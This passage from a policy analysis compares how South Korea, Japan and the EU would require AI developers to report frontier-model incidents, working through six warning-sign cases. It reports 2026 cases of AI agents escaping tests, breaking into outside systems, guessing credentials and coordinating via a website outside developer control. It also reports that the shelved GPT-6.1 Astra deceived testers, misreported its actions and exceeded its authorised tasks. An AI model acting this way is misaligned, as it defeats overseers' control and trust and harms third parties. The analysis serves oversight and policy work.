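Most frontier developers are based outside South Korea. According to Baker Botts, the draft Decree implemented the principle that the Act also applies to conduct abroad if it affects the South Korean market. For some foreign companies, the Act provides for a domestic representative whom the ministry can contact and who has an address or place of business in the country.

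A company with no address or place of business of its own in South Korea must appoint a representative if it meets any of the following conditions, which Shin & Kim set out:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, roughly $670 million.
- Its revenue from AI services in that year was at least 10 billion won, roughly $6.7 million.
- Its AI products or services had more than one million South Korean users a day on average in the last three months of that year.
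- MSIT has fined it for disobeying a corrective order.

The representative's tasks include submitting the Article 32 results for a high-compute system, asking MSIT whether a product counts as "high-impact AI" (a separate category that covers uses such as hiring and lending), and helping to carry out the safety measures for such products. Shin & Kim do not mention incident reports. If MSIT adopts the 24-hour deadline, it will need to say whether the representative or the foreign headquarters must meet it. A representative can only report what headquarters tells it, so even a short delay abroad could make the report late.

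Large American developers would easily meet the revenue conditions. A new foreign company that has trained a powerful model but earns little might not meet them. It may still have duties under Article 32, but MSIT would have nobody in the country to ask about those duties.

### What happens if a company submits nothing

Developers do not appear to face a fine just for failing to submit results. Shin & Kim list fines for not telling users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI and for not appointing a domestic representative, but none for high-compute systems. Kyunghyang Shinmun writes that breaking the Act's obligations can lead to a fine of up to 30 million won, which sounds broader. Min, Kwak and Cho (2026), in *‘AI 워터마크’ 사업자에만 의무… 과태료 처분 1년 이상 유예*, write more precisely that a company can receive this fine if it does not obey a corrective order.

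MSIT would therefore have to take several steps to penalise a silent developer. It would first need to suspect a breach, or receive a report or complaint about one. It could then demand documents or send officials to investigate. If it found a breach, it could order the company to correct it, and could fine the company only if it disobeyed the order.

According to Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, an article in a Columbia University law journal, South Korea's maximum fine is about $20,000. The EU's maximum is at least €15 million. The Korean fine alone would not persuade a frontier developer to comply. Park notes that MSIT can also issue suspension orders. Obeying an order to suspend a service could cost a company far more in lost business than the fine.

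A complaint can start this process, so MSIT does not depend entirely on the developer's honesty. An engineer who knows that a company has hidden an incident could report it for breaking Article 32. But a complaint has to concern a breach of the law. Without a binding notice that requires incident reports, a company that has a risk management system and has submitted its file may not be breaking any rule by keeping an incident to itself.

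#### The grace period

MSIT has also promised not to use most of these powers for at least a year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. Until then, it will investigate and impose fines only in exceptional cases, such as fatal accidents or serious human rights violations, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026).

Developers must assess and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, but during the grace period MSIT will normally investigate compliance only after a death or something similarly serious. A complaint about a near miss would probably not trigger an investigation.

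In the meantime, companies can get advice from a help desk, which keeps consultations confidential and lets callers remain anonymous. Min and colleagues report that it received about ten inquiries on the Act's first day. A developer could ask whether its model is above the threshold, and MSIT would not learn which company had asked.

### Official reactions to the incidents of 2026

South Korea's government did refer to that summer's break-ins, but in a document with no legal force. It adopted national ethics principles for AI on 21 August 2026, and *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시* (Jeong, 2026) reports that MSIT announced them three days later. A footnote in the background to the principles mentions a model that went beyond its intended scope during a performance evaluation and gained access to outside systems. *대한민국 정부가 공개한 '인공지능 윤리원칙'* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for software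 developers, quotes the footnote.

According to the footnote, the model's developer had made the case public. The footnote does not mention a report to the ministry, so officials may have learned of the case from the public disclosure, although private contact is also possible. If MSIT still believed that no model met the criteria, it would not have expected OpenAI or Anthropic to submit anything under Article 32. No submission from any developer is publicly known.

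In September, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon said that South Korea had no room to slow down and called for responsible development instead, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). The ministry was then revising its guidelines on high-impact AI to clarify which products belong in that category. Those guidelines concern how people use an AI system, so they would not require a developer to report that its frontier model had escaped from a test.

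### Criticism and proposed changes

Kim Kyung-man, the head of MSIT's AI policy office, told reporters in January that he did not think the Act was perfect and that the ministry would work on amendments while applying it, SBS reported. Similarly, Park quotes the chairman of the National Assembly's judiciary committee, who had wanted the bill to go ahead "with the passenger doors open" and thought that later amendments could complete it.

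In March 2026, MSIT set up a working group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to review the Act. BSA, which is taking part, expects the group to consider whether total compute is still a suitable criterion in Article 32, whether the article's duties should apply to models or to the systems built on them, and which companies should have those duties.

Compute is useful as a criterion because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, has also criticised the use of compute as a criterion. The ministry responds by combining compute with the other two criteria, but these can only remove models from the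 rules. A developer has no duties under Article 32 for a dangerous model below 10^26 FLOP, whatever the model's likely impact.

BSA wants the duties to apply to models because the threshold measures the compute used to train a model. This would make the developer clearly responsible when hundreds of products use the same model. But an agent's dangerous behaviour can also depend on the tools and permissions that another company gives it, which a duty limited to models might miss.

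Park criticises the Act for putting everyone who develops AI or offers products based on it into one category, "AI business operator", and leaving MSIT to divide the duties between them. MSIT's rules assign the safety duties to developers, but Park argues that the ministry divided responsibility poorly elsewhere. He also objects that several provisions protect only the users of an AI product, when the product may harm other people too. This objection is weaker for safety incidents, because the 2026 draft refers to harm to "a person", which would include non-users such as the owner of a website that an agent attacks.

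Park wants South Korea to define the roles of different companies more clearly and to rely more on international industry standards. He is not neutral, since he chaired the group whose draft served as a model for the amendments that the country's presidential AI council has called for. He also discloses that the ministry he criticises helped fund his research.

BSA has asked MSIT to postpone the notice until the working group has finished and the ministry has settled any amendments. BSA argues that companies would otherwise build reporting procedures for rules that may soon change. Park writes that the South Korean government has carefully considered the views of American technology companies in the past, partly because of the alliance with the United States and possible trade disputes, so MSIT may well take the request seriously. But the duty to monitor safety incidents is already in force.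 If MSIT agreed to wait, a developer could detect a serious incident through the system that Article 32 requires and still have no deadline for telling the ministry.

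## How Japan's government investigates harms from AI

Japan's AI Promotion Act leaves it to the government to investigate how AI has harmed people. The Act does not require companies to report incidents or penalize them for ignoring officials' questions. The government investigated the chatbot Grok this way in January 2026. In November, it outlined an amendment that would require some providers to report serious incidents.

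### What Article 16 has the government do

Fact-finding under Article 16 has four steps:

1. Officials collect information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad.
2. They analyse cases in which someone infringed citizens' rights or interests by developing or using AI for a wrongful purpose or in an inappropriate way.
3. They consider countermeasures.
4. They give guidance, advice or information to companies, research institutes and others, or take "other necessary measures".

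The harm in the second step doesn't have to be severe. Article 3 of the Act, as translated by Japanese Law Translation, gives crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples of what can result from improper development or use. Officials can therefore examine much smaller harms than those the EU counts as serious incidents.

It is less clear whether the government can examine a near miss. On 27 May 2025, the day before the Diet (Japan's parliament) passed the Act, a committee member asked whether it would help prevent AI-generated child pornography. Minister Minoru Kiuchi replied that the government expected to use Article 16 when existing laws could not easily deal with a case and people's rights might be infringed. *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, a page on a website that indexes Diet records, quotes his answer. His wording is broader than Article 16, which refers to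 infringements that have already happened.

In October 2026, at least one member of a government working group read Article 16 more narrowly, saying that it presupposes an infringement, according to a summary of the minutes in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). It was therefore unclear whether the government could ask for reports when there was only a risk of infringement.

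The first step can avoid this problem because it isn't limited to harm. Officials may collect information about how AI is developing, such as whether a new model can break into computer networks, before anyone is hurt, but companies don't have to provide it.

An AI agent that escapes from a test also fits the second step poorly, because the company running the test had no wrongful purpose. Officials could argue that testing a dangerous model without isolating it properly is an "inappropriate method" of development. That reading seems reasonable, but they would still need to show that the escape infringed the rights or interests of Japanese citizens.

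### What companies have to do

Article 7 is effectively the only one of the Act's 28 articles addressed to companies, according to *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers. It states that companies "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. The duty applies to anyone who intends to develop or provide AI products, or to use AI in a business. A frontier developer therefore has this duty even before it releases a model, as long as it intends to turn the model into a product. Universities and other research institutes have a weaker duty under Article 6, to "endeavor" to cooperate.

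The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the Prime Minister and the rest of the Cabinet, can also approach companies directly. Under Article 25, it may request materials, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public agencies if it finds this necessary for its work. It may ask anyone else, including private companies, for "necessary cooperation" only if it finds this "particularly necessary". That cooperation could include handing over documents, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply.

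Refusing may breach Article 7, but a company can refuse in practice because the Act provides no penalty and gives officials no power to search offices or seize logs. At the working group's first meeting, one member said this voluntary way of gathering information works in some cases but not others. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), which relies largely on the website Startup Fortune, reports that the government admits in its outline of the amendment that some providers did not cooperate.

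Companies also have little assurance about how the government will handle the information they provide. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's confidentiality rules for reports to the AI Office. Officials presumably have to follow Japan's general rules on official secrets, but a company deciding whether to describe an unfixed security flaw might want a more specific promise of confidentiality.

### Naming companies in public

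The Act does not mention publishing the names of companies that cause harm or refuse to cooperate. The most plausible legal basis for naming them is the last step of Article 16, which lets the government provide information to companies, research institutes and "other people" and take other necessary measures. On a broad reading, "other people" includes the public.

A minister can also name a company at a press conference, as happened with Grok. This puts pressure on a business that depends on Japanese users or advertisers, but less on a developer with few customers in Japan.

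Naming companies does little to bring out early warnings, because officials can name a company only after they learn of the problem. It may also discourage companies from coming forward, because the Act doesn't protect a developer that reports a near miss from being named by a minister.

### The Grok inquiry

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and available on his social media platform, X. Around the start of 2026, users used it to make large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent, and posted them on X. Governments including Malaysia's and Italy's complained, and several opened investigations. Japanese officials could learn of the problem without a report from xAI because anyone using X could see the images.

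The Cabinet Office, which is responsible for the AI Promotion Act, led Japan's response. On 16 January, Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the office had asked X to improve its safeguards and curb AI-generated sexualised images. According to The Straits Times' *Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images*, officials had also sent X written questions about how it prevented deepfakes and other images that violate people's privacy, intellectual property or control over their likeness. Kyodo's *Japan calls on X to take measures against AI-generated sexualized images* adds that the government wanted X to report how it planned to address the problem and might issue guidance under the Act if nothing improved.

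The first request was therefore milder than formal guidance, which is roughly the strongest step the Act allows. Onoda also said legal steps were possible, but these would have had to rest on other laws. The Cabinet Office was coordinating with the Justice Ministry, the National Police Agency and the Communications Ministry.

X had not replied by the time Onoda spoke, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). Two days earlier, xAI had said that it had stopped Grok users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The News International's *Japan launches probe into 'Grok AI' following global scrutiny over 'inappropriate' content* (2026) reports that xAI also blocked users in places "where it's illegal" from generating images of people in revealing clothing, but did not name those places. Onoda objected that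 people could still create such images.

It is hard to tell how much Japan contributed to these changes. The Cabinet Office may have contacted X before 14 January, but Britain, Canada, California and the EU were pressing the company at about the same time, and Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok. Japan had some commercial influence because it is X's largest market outside the United States. It is unclear whether X later answered the written questions or whether the Cabinet Office later issued formal guidance.

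The Japanese government had made a similar request in 2025, when it asked OpenAI to improve its video generator Sora. Users were making videos that closely resembled Japanese anime. As with Grok, the evidence was material that people had made with the product and others could see.

### Where the government's information comes from

Officials can learn a lot about a public product from the press, social media and foreign regulators. They can also ask other public bodies for information. For example, if a victim complains to the police, the headquarters can use Article 25 to ask the police what they know. But the Act does not create a separate channel for complaints, and it has no equivalent of the AI Office's whistleblower tool, so an engineer who wanted to report a near miss would have to work out which official to approach.

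The Japan AI Safety Institute could help with the technical work. Its chief researcher presented a design for an AI incident response system in May 2026. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026) describes the system as extending cybersecurity incident response to AI systems. Incident response means containing an attack or failure and restoring normal service. It makes an organisation better prepared for an incident, but does not by itself require a foreign developer to tell the institute about one.

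#### Voluntary reports under the Hiroshima Process

Japan has also promoted voluntary reporting internationally. During Japan's G7 presidency in 2023, the G7 countries launched the Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should work towards sharing information and reporting incidents among themselves and with governments, civil society and academics. Since 2025, developers have been able to answer a standard questionnaire on how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers.

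The questionnaire covers incident management, but its questions are mainly about a company's procedures. A developer can explain how its staff handle incidents without describing any particular one. An official could use the answers to find out whom to contact at a company or what records it should have. The answers would be of little use for discovering a recent incident, such as the company's AI agents breaking into a server.

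#### Guidelines for business

Japan's AI guidelines for business are voluntary too. The first edition, from 2024, adopted the Hiroshima principle on sharing and reporting incidents for developers of advanced systems. The government has since updated the guidelines to cover AI agents. According to The Japan News' *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt* (2026), the government asked companies in a February 2026 draft to set up systems to prevent agents from malfunctioning and people from misusing them. It also asked that humans make certain decisions. For example, an agent would need the customer's consent to sell an expensive item.

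Precautions like these could prevent some incidents, and companies' records could help them investigate others. The guidelines carry no penalties, but One Asia Lawyers, which dates the latest version to 31 March 2026, warns companies not to treat them as optional, because they set the standard of conduct that the Act does not specify. Even so, a developer that follows every precaution but does not report an incident breaks no binding rule in the Act.

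### The case for a voluntary approach

In December 2024, a Japanese government panel recommended a law that would let officials ask companies in Japan and abroad for information after a serious problem. According to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024), the panel wanted legal restrictions only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily, because it feared that excessive regulation would hold back innovation. The official summary, *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要*, says the panel heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, and proposed leaving the use of AI in essential services to the laws for each industry.

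The government also had an economic reason. In *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), the Cabinet Office explains that Japan lagged behind in developing and using AI and that many citizens felt uneasy about it. The government wanted to encourage AI while adding to the protections already in criminal law and industry rules.

This approach is also faster. Officials could question X without waiting for a company to finish its internal investigation, calculating how much compute xAI had used to train Grok, or deciding whether the images met the definition of a serious incident. Under compulsory reporting, companies can spend weeks arguing about questions like these.

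This flexibility helps only after officials have noticed a problem. Grok's images were on a public platform with tens of millions of users in Japan, but a developer's test logs are on its own servers. If an agent breaks out of a test and nobody outside the company notices, officials have no reason to investigate. The working group's minutes record the point that existing industry laws regulate situations close to the actual use of AI, so no rules cover the stage at which companies develop and experiment with models.

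Cooperation may also be least reliable where it matters most, on problems that are not yet public. A company has good reasons to answer questions about a problem everyone already knows about, since silence looks bad, but much less reason to volunteer one that could delay a product or lead to lawsuits. The panel's own principle supports compulsory reporting here, because voluntary action is hard to expect.

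### The proposal for compulsory reporting

In a June 2026 draft of its new AI plan, the Japanese government warned of cyberattacks that exploit AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks*. In the final plan, which the Cabinet approved on 14 July, the government committed to continually reviewing its AI rules, including the Act.

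The working group first met on 28 October. The government had set it up because of growing concern that people might misuse highly capable AI, or that such AI might behave unexpectedly and endanger lives. The government did not name any incidents, but its description fits the agent break-ins of that summer. At the meeting, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, said it was no longer enough to debate whether to tighten or loosen regulation. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) had made much the same point in May, in a section on moving from "More or Less Regulation" to "Designing Trust".

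At its second meeting, on 11 November, the group heard from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three Japanese companies. Officials proposed binding rules only where a highly capable model poses certain grave risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover ordinary models and less serious risks from the most capable ones. Under the binding rules, providers would have to take safety measures and report to the state, which could issue recommendations and then orders.

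A government panel presented a fuller outline of the amendment on 27 November. The table compares it with the current Act, following Infobae's account.

| | Act in force | Outline of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Anyone who develops or provides AI products or uses AI in business | Providers of high-performance services with enough users in Japan to pose a risk |
| What triggers a report | Nothing; officials have to ask | The provider detects serious harm or a concrete risk of it |
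| Deadline | None | Undecided |
| Strongest measure | Guidance and advice | An order to correct the problem |
| Penalty | None | For disobeying an order or ignoring a request for a report |

The outline refers to California's usual 15-day reporting deadline and to the 72-hour deadline in laws that New York and Illinois plan to apply from 2027. The Japanese business newspaper Nikkei reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $627,000), but the official text gives no figure.

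#### Whether the duty would cover danger

The words "concrete risk" matter most for early warning, because they would extend the duty to dangers that have not yet caused harm. A provider might have to report a model's ability to attack power stations before anyone had used it. Other accounts don't mention concrete risk. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* describes a duty to report incidents, including those in which an AI system malfunctions, while *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo report, refers to serious accidents. These may be shorter descriptions of the same rule, or the government may not have settled the wording. If the bill required reports only of serious accidents, it would provide much less early warning.

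As with any danger trigger, the provider would be the first to decide whether a risk was concrete. A successful attack in a realistic test seems concrete enough. A vague finding that a model had become better at writing malicious code might or might not count, and a provider worried about its release date would probably decide that it didn't.

#### What would happen to a provider that kept quiet

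The penalties wouldn't cover a failure to report by itself. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), on an earlier version of the outline from 18 November, likewise reports that companies would be punished only for ignoring requests for reports or disobeying orders. A provider that discovered a serious danger on 1 June 2028 and told nobody would break its duty to report, but officials couldn't fine it without first requesting a report or ordering a correction, and they might not know there was anything to ask about.

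The government could reduce this problem by regularly asking every covered provider whether it had found any serious risks. It could then fine any provider that ignored the question, even without a specific suspicion. Whether this would work depends on how the bill defines a request for a report and whether it also punishes false answers.

Shiozaki said the aim was to ensure that the government could get enough information when necessary or in an emergency. The amendment would help once officials knew whom to question. On-site inspections could also help, but the outline only proposes considering whether the government needs that power, how to limit it, and how to protect trade secrets.

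#### Unreleased models and foreign developers

The proposed duty applies to providers of services, so it may not cover models that companies are still testing. On 11 November, officials left open how to regulate research, development and the provision of services. The later outline excludes services that have no link to Japan and no expected users there. If an American developer's unreleased model escaped from a test in California, the developer could argue that the model was not yet a service, even if its other products had millions of Japanese users.

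The rules would cover foreign companies that serve Japanese users. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reports that the government seems to have OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Working group members worried that rules Japan could not enforce abroad would burden mainly domestic companies. One member expected a compute threshold to become outdated and suggested also measuring what models can do. It is also unclear who would report incidents involving a model whose weights anyone can download and whose original developer officials can't identify.

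The government plans to hold a public consultation and submit the bill to the Diet's ordinary session in 2027. SBS's *일본, AI 안전 의무 법제화 추진…위반 시 벌칙 신설*, citing the newspaper Mainichi, reported after the November meeting that the overall plan was due by the end of the year. Until an amendment takes effect, the government will depend on Article 16 and on companies' willingness to answer.

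## Six warning signs put through the three sets of rules

Applying the three laws to the same events makes their differences easier to see. The six cases below range from a worrying test result to an obvious harm.

1. Tests before release show that a model deceives people and exceeds its authority, and the developer cancels the release.
2. An agent under test breaks into another company's systems.
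3. Agents use an outside website to exchange messages and do little measurable damage.
4. Someone steals the weights of a released model.
5. A released model gives a user substantial help towards a biological weapon, and the developer blocks the account before anyone is hurt.
6. Users of a released model make sexualised images of real people in large numbers.

Cases 1, 2, 3 and 6 are based on events of 2026. The stolen weights and the biological weapon are hypothetical, although Wei and Heim cite reports that general-purpose AI has helped people plan attacks with explosives. On their scale, the cancelled model is a hazard, the blocked user is a near miss and the images are a harm. The stolen weights fit the scale less well because their study excludes attacks on AI systems.

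The table assumes that the developer does business in all three places, has signed the EU's Code of Practice and used more than 10^26 FLOP to train the model. It also assumes that the model meets South Korea's other two criteria and that MSIT has not adopted its draft notice on incidents. A "report" here is any document in which the developer would have to disclose the event to a government, including the EU's Model Report and the Korean file of results. "Arguable" means a lawyer could seriously defend either answer.

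| Case | EU: AI Act | EU: Code of Practice | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cancelled release | Not required: no listed harm (Article 3(49)) | Arguable: Model Report (Commitment 7) | Arguable (Article 32) | Not required (Article 7) |
| 2. Break-in during a test | Arguable: listed harm (Article 3(49)) and testing (Article 2(8)) | Required within 5 days if the breach is serious (Measure 9.3) | Arguable (Article 32) | Not required (Article 7) |
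| 3. Messages on a website | Not required: no listed harm (Article 3(49)) | Arguable: breach (Measure 9.3) or Model Report (Commitment 7) | Arguable (Article 32) | Not required (Article 7) |
| 4. Stolen weights | Arguable (Article 3(49)) | Required within 5 days (Measure 9.3) | Arguable (Article 32) | Not required (Article 7) |
| 5. Help with a biological weapon | Not required: no harm yet (Article 3(49)) | Arguable: updated Model Report (Commitment 7) | Arguable (Article 32) | Not required (Article 7) |
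| 6. Sexualised images | Required: fundamental rights (Article 3(49)) | Required within 15 days (Measure 9.3) | Arguable (Article 32) | Not required (Article 7), but officials can investigate (Article 16) |

The result under Japan's rules is the same for all six warning signs because Article 7 obliges companies to cooperate with the government but does not require them to contact it first. The cases differ only in whether officials would know there was something to ask about.

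The outcome under South Korea's rules is the same in every case because it depends on whether the "results" that developers submit under Article 32 include individual incidents. MSIT could argue that a submission that omits incidents the developer detected contains no results. But the ministry would first have to drop its position that no model meets the criteria.

The answers vary the most under the EU's rules, partly because the Act's definition of a serious incident is hard to apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, and that companies have widely criticised this.

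### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

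According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes reached for outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe, and had become less likely to stop before it finished a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. The cancellation kept the model from the public, but it still exists, and OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of these problems and continue refining the underlying model.

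The AI Act does not require a report because the tests led to none of the four listed harms. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Neither account of GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation mentions an escape.

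Under the Code, OpenAI would have had to describe these test results in a Model Report by the time it placed the model on the EU market. Because it cancelled the release, it may never have to. So the AI Office would have received more information about the model if OpenAI had judged it safe enough to release.

There are two arguments for a Model Report anyway, and the first concerns internal use. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys an AI system internally, or once someone in the EU uses the system's output. The Act might therefore apply if a European employee received work from a model running in California. The Commission also accepts that internal use of a systemic-risk model can count as placing it on the market. If OpenAI's staff used GPT-6.1 Astra for their work, a Model Report may have been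 due even though no customer ever had access.

The other argument is that the tests cast doubt on the older model, which OpenAI does sell. If both models share the tendency to misreport their actions, OpenAI's justification for accepting the older model's risks may no longer hold, and it would have to update that model's report. OpenAI could answer that the problem is new, since the older model did better in this respect.

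The AI Office can also question OpenAI. According to Uuk, the office's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A model that misdescribes its own work is an obvious example. The Commission could demand documents under Article 91, and Mondaq notes that a provider risks a fine for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But OpenAI could object that Article 55 never applied to a model it did not put on the market.

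Of the three sets of rules, South Korea's law most clearly covers these test results, because Article 32 requires developers to identify and assess risks during development as well as after release. A developer that found deception and left it out of its file would be omitting information the article requires. But the file has no known deadline. MSIT's 2025 draft would have allowed one month for a new risk.

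In Japan, officials could ask OpenAI about the tests as part of their general research into AI, but OpenAI could decline without penalty. Officials would know what to ask because OpenAI had announced its decision. If a developer cancelled an unannounced model, outsiders would have no reason to suspect anything had happened.

### Agents that leave their test environment

The break-in is arguable under the AI Act because of two disputes. The first is whether it caused any of the four harms. Fischer and Presta reach a different conclusion about Hugging Face from Bastians and Herbosch. The second is whether the Act applies to testing at all. Constantin reports that lawyers who think it doesn't rely on the research exemption. A recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu supports them, because it extends the exemption beyond scientific research to "product-oriented research, testing and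 development activity" before a model goes on the market.

That exemption does not clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. Arnold and Llerena write that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. If OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, the exemption is a weak defence for that model's part in the attack. OpenAI could reply that it had switched off the model's filters against dangerous cyber activity and had never sold it in that form. No court has decided how much a provider must change a model before the law treats it as a different one.

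The Commission's condition, an effect on the EU market, also has limits. When an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare statistics portal in Australia, the effect on Europe was probably slight, although the same behaviour could as easily have affected a European health service. On the Commission's reading, whether the AI Office has a right to be told about a dangerous agent can depend on where the victim is. According to Punto Informatico, the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal disputes with the companies.

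The Code avoids most of this for signatories because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches also applies during testing. It is still unclear which breaches count as "serious".

If the developer keeps quiet, the victim may still notice the break-in, as Hugging Face did. This is less likely when the agent doesn't force its way in, because a login with a correct password looks much like any other login. According to Soares, Google said its Gemini model had found information online and guessed login credentials that it believed were within the scope of the test.

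The case of the website messages is different because the damage is so small. Posting thousands of notes on a neglected site kills nobody and breaks no infrastructure, so the Act does not require a report. Officials should worry that the agents found a way to coordinate outside their developer's control, but coordination is not one of the four harms. Because each post is harmless, the warning is visible only in the pattern, and Fernández Ashman and colleagues think the Commission's draft guidance misses this kind of case.

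Under the Code, much depends on how the agents got access. If they only wrote on pages that anyone may edit, that would be hard to call a cybersecurity breach. If they also tried to exploit security flaws in the site, as some agents did on DseWiki, there is a stronger case for a report within five days, though a failed attempt may not be a serious breach. Without a serious breach, the episode is at most a near miss, which could require an update to the Model Report if the model is already on the market.

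Japan would find it difficult to investigate either case as an infringement. Article 16 refers to the rights and interests of Japanese citizens, and the owner of a small German website is not a Japanese citizen. Officials could still collect information about the agents' behaviour if they heard about it.

### Stolen weights

The theft of a model's weights is the clearest example of a difference between the Act and the Code. Signatories to the Code must report it within five days, but the wording of Article 3(49) of the Act suggests that other providers do not have to.

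The Commission could argue that the theft harms property, because the weights lose much of their value once a competitor or criminal also has them. But the main test in the draft guidance is whether the property can still be used for its intended purpose, and the developer can still use its own copy that way. The Commission's stronger argument is that it already treats such breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines and reporting template, though neither binds a court.

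In South Korea, the theft would make parts of the developer's existing file wrong, because a risk assessment that relies on filters and account bans does not describe a copy running on the thief's computers. That is a good reason to submit a new assessment, but the Act sets no deadline for one. In Japan, officials would have little basis for an investigation until someone used the stolen model against people there.

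The developer is also the only party likely to report the theft. The thief won't, and the public sees no change in the product. The developer may be the only other party that knows, and it has reasons to stay silent, such as its share price and its customers' trust. If it does, the most plausible alternative source is a whistleblower on its security team.

### Help with a biological weapon

Suppose a user spends three weeks asking a released model about a dangerous pathogen, and the answers go well beyond what the user could find in a library. The developer's monitoring system then flags the conversations, and staff block the account. No one is ill, and the user has not yet made anything.

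The AI Act requires the developer to manage this risk but not to report this event. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) quotes the Commission's list of systemic risks, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. However, Article 3(49) does not cover averted dangers.

A user whose account has been blocked may have saved the answers and could continue with another company's model. Police could look for the user and other developers could watch for similar questions, but only if someone told them. A responsible developer would probably call the police, but Article 55 does not require it to.

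What the Code requires depends on what the developer wrote in its Model Report. If the developer had argued that the model refuses such requests, three weeks of useful answers would undermine that argument, and it would have to update the report. If it had argued that its monitoring catches users who get past the refusals, it could present the blocked account as proof that the system works, and it would not have to update the report, even though the model had given the same help. The AI Office could dispute the monitoring argument by pointing to the three weeks of answers, but only if it knew about the case.

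Even a required update would be slow, because the Code sets no deadline for the risk assessment that must come first. By comparison, the theft of a file must be reported within five days.

A Korean file would probably already mention biological misuse, because it is one of the best-known risks of frontier models. The developer could therefore argue that the case revealed nothing new, while MSIT could answer that it revealed how well the safeguards work. Japan's Article 16 covers people who use AI for a wrongful purpose, which fits this user, but the second step of fact-finding also refers to an infringement of someone's rights, which has not happened.

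All of this assumes that the developer can see what users do. If it had published the weights for anyone to download, it would have no account to block and no conversations to check. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) explains that providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents whether their models are open or closed. But the provider of an open model has far fewer ways to learn of an incident it must report.

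### Sexualised images of real people

This case fits the EU's definition best of the six. Making and spreading sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent interferes with their privacy and their control over personal data, both of which the Charter protects. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the interference must be significant and on a large scale, and this case meets both conditions. Some victims might also suffer psychological illness serious enough to count as harm to health.

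A developer could object that this case differs from the draft's examples of rights infringements, but the objection is weak because the definition includes indirect causes and a developer could easily foresee users asking for these images. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* lists the examples, such as biometric systems that often misidentify people from certain backgrounds. In each of them the system itself treats people wrongly, whereas here the model produces images that users ask for.

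A better objection is that a separate model produced the images. If a chatbot passes image requests to a smaller image model, that model may not be in the systemic-risk class, in which case Article 55 would not cover an incident that it alone caused. The provider would then have to show that its large model played no part in producing the images.

The EU's 15-day deadline matters less here than in the other cases, because the evidence is public. According to AP, the EU intends to track the use of AI for sexually explicit material and fake photos and videos, so officials should find such images without an incident report. They could still learn from a report how many images users made and which safeguard failed.

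Japan's approach also works best here, as the Grok inquiry showed. South Korea's Article 32 is a poor fit by comparison, because a compliance file mentioning the images would reach MSIT long after newspapers had reported on them.

### California's SB 53

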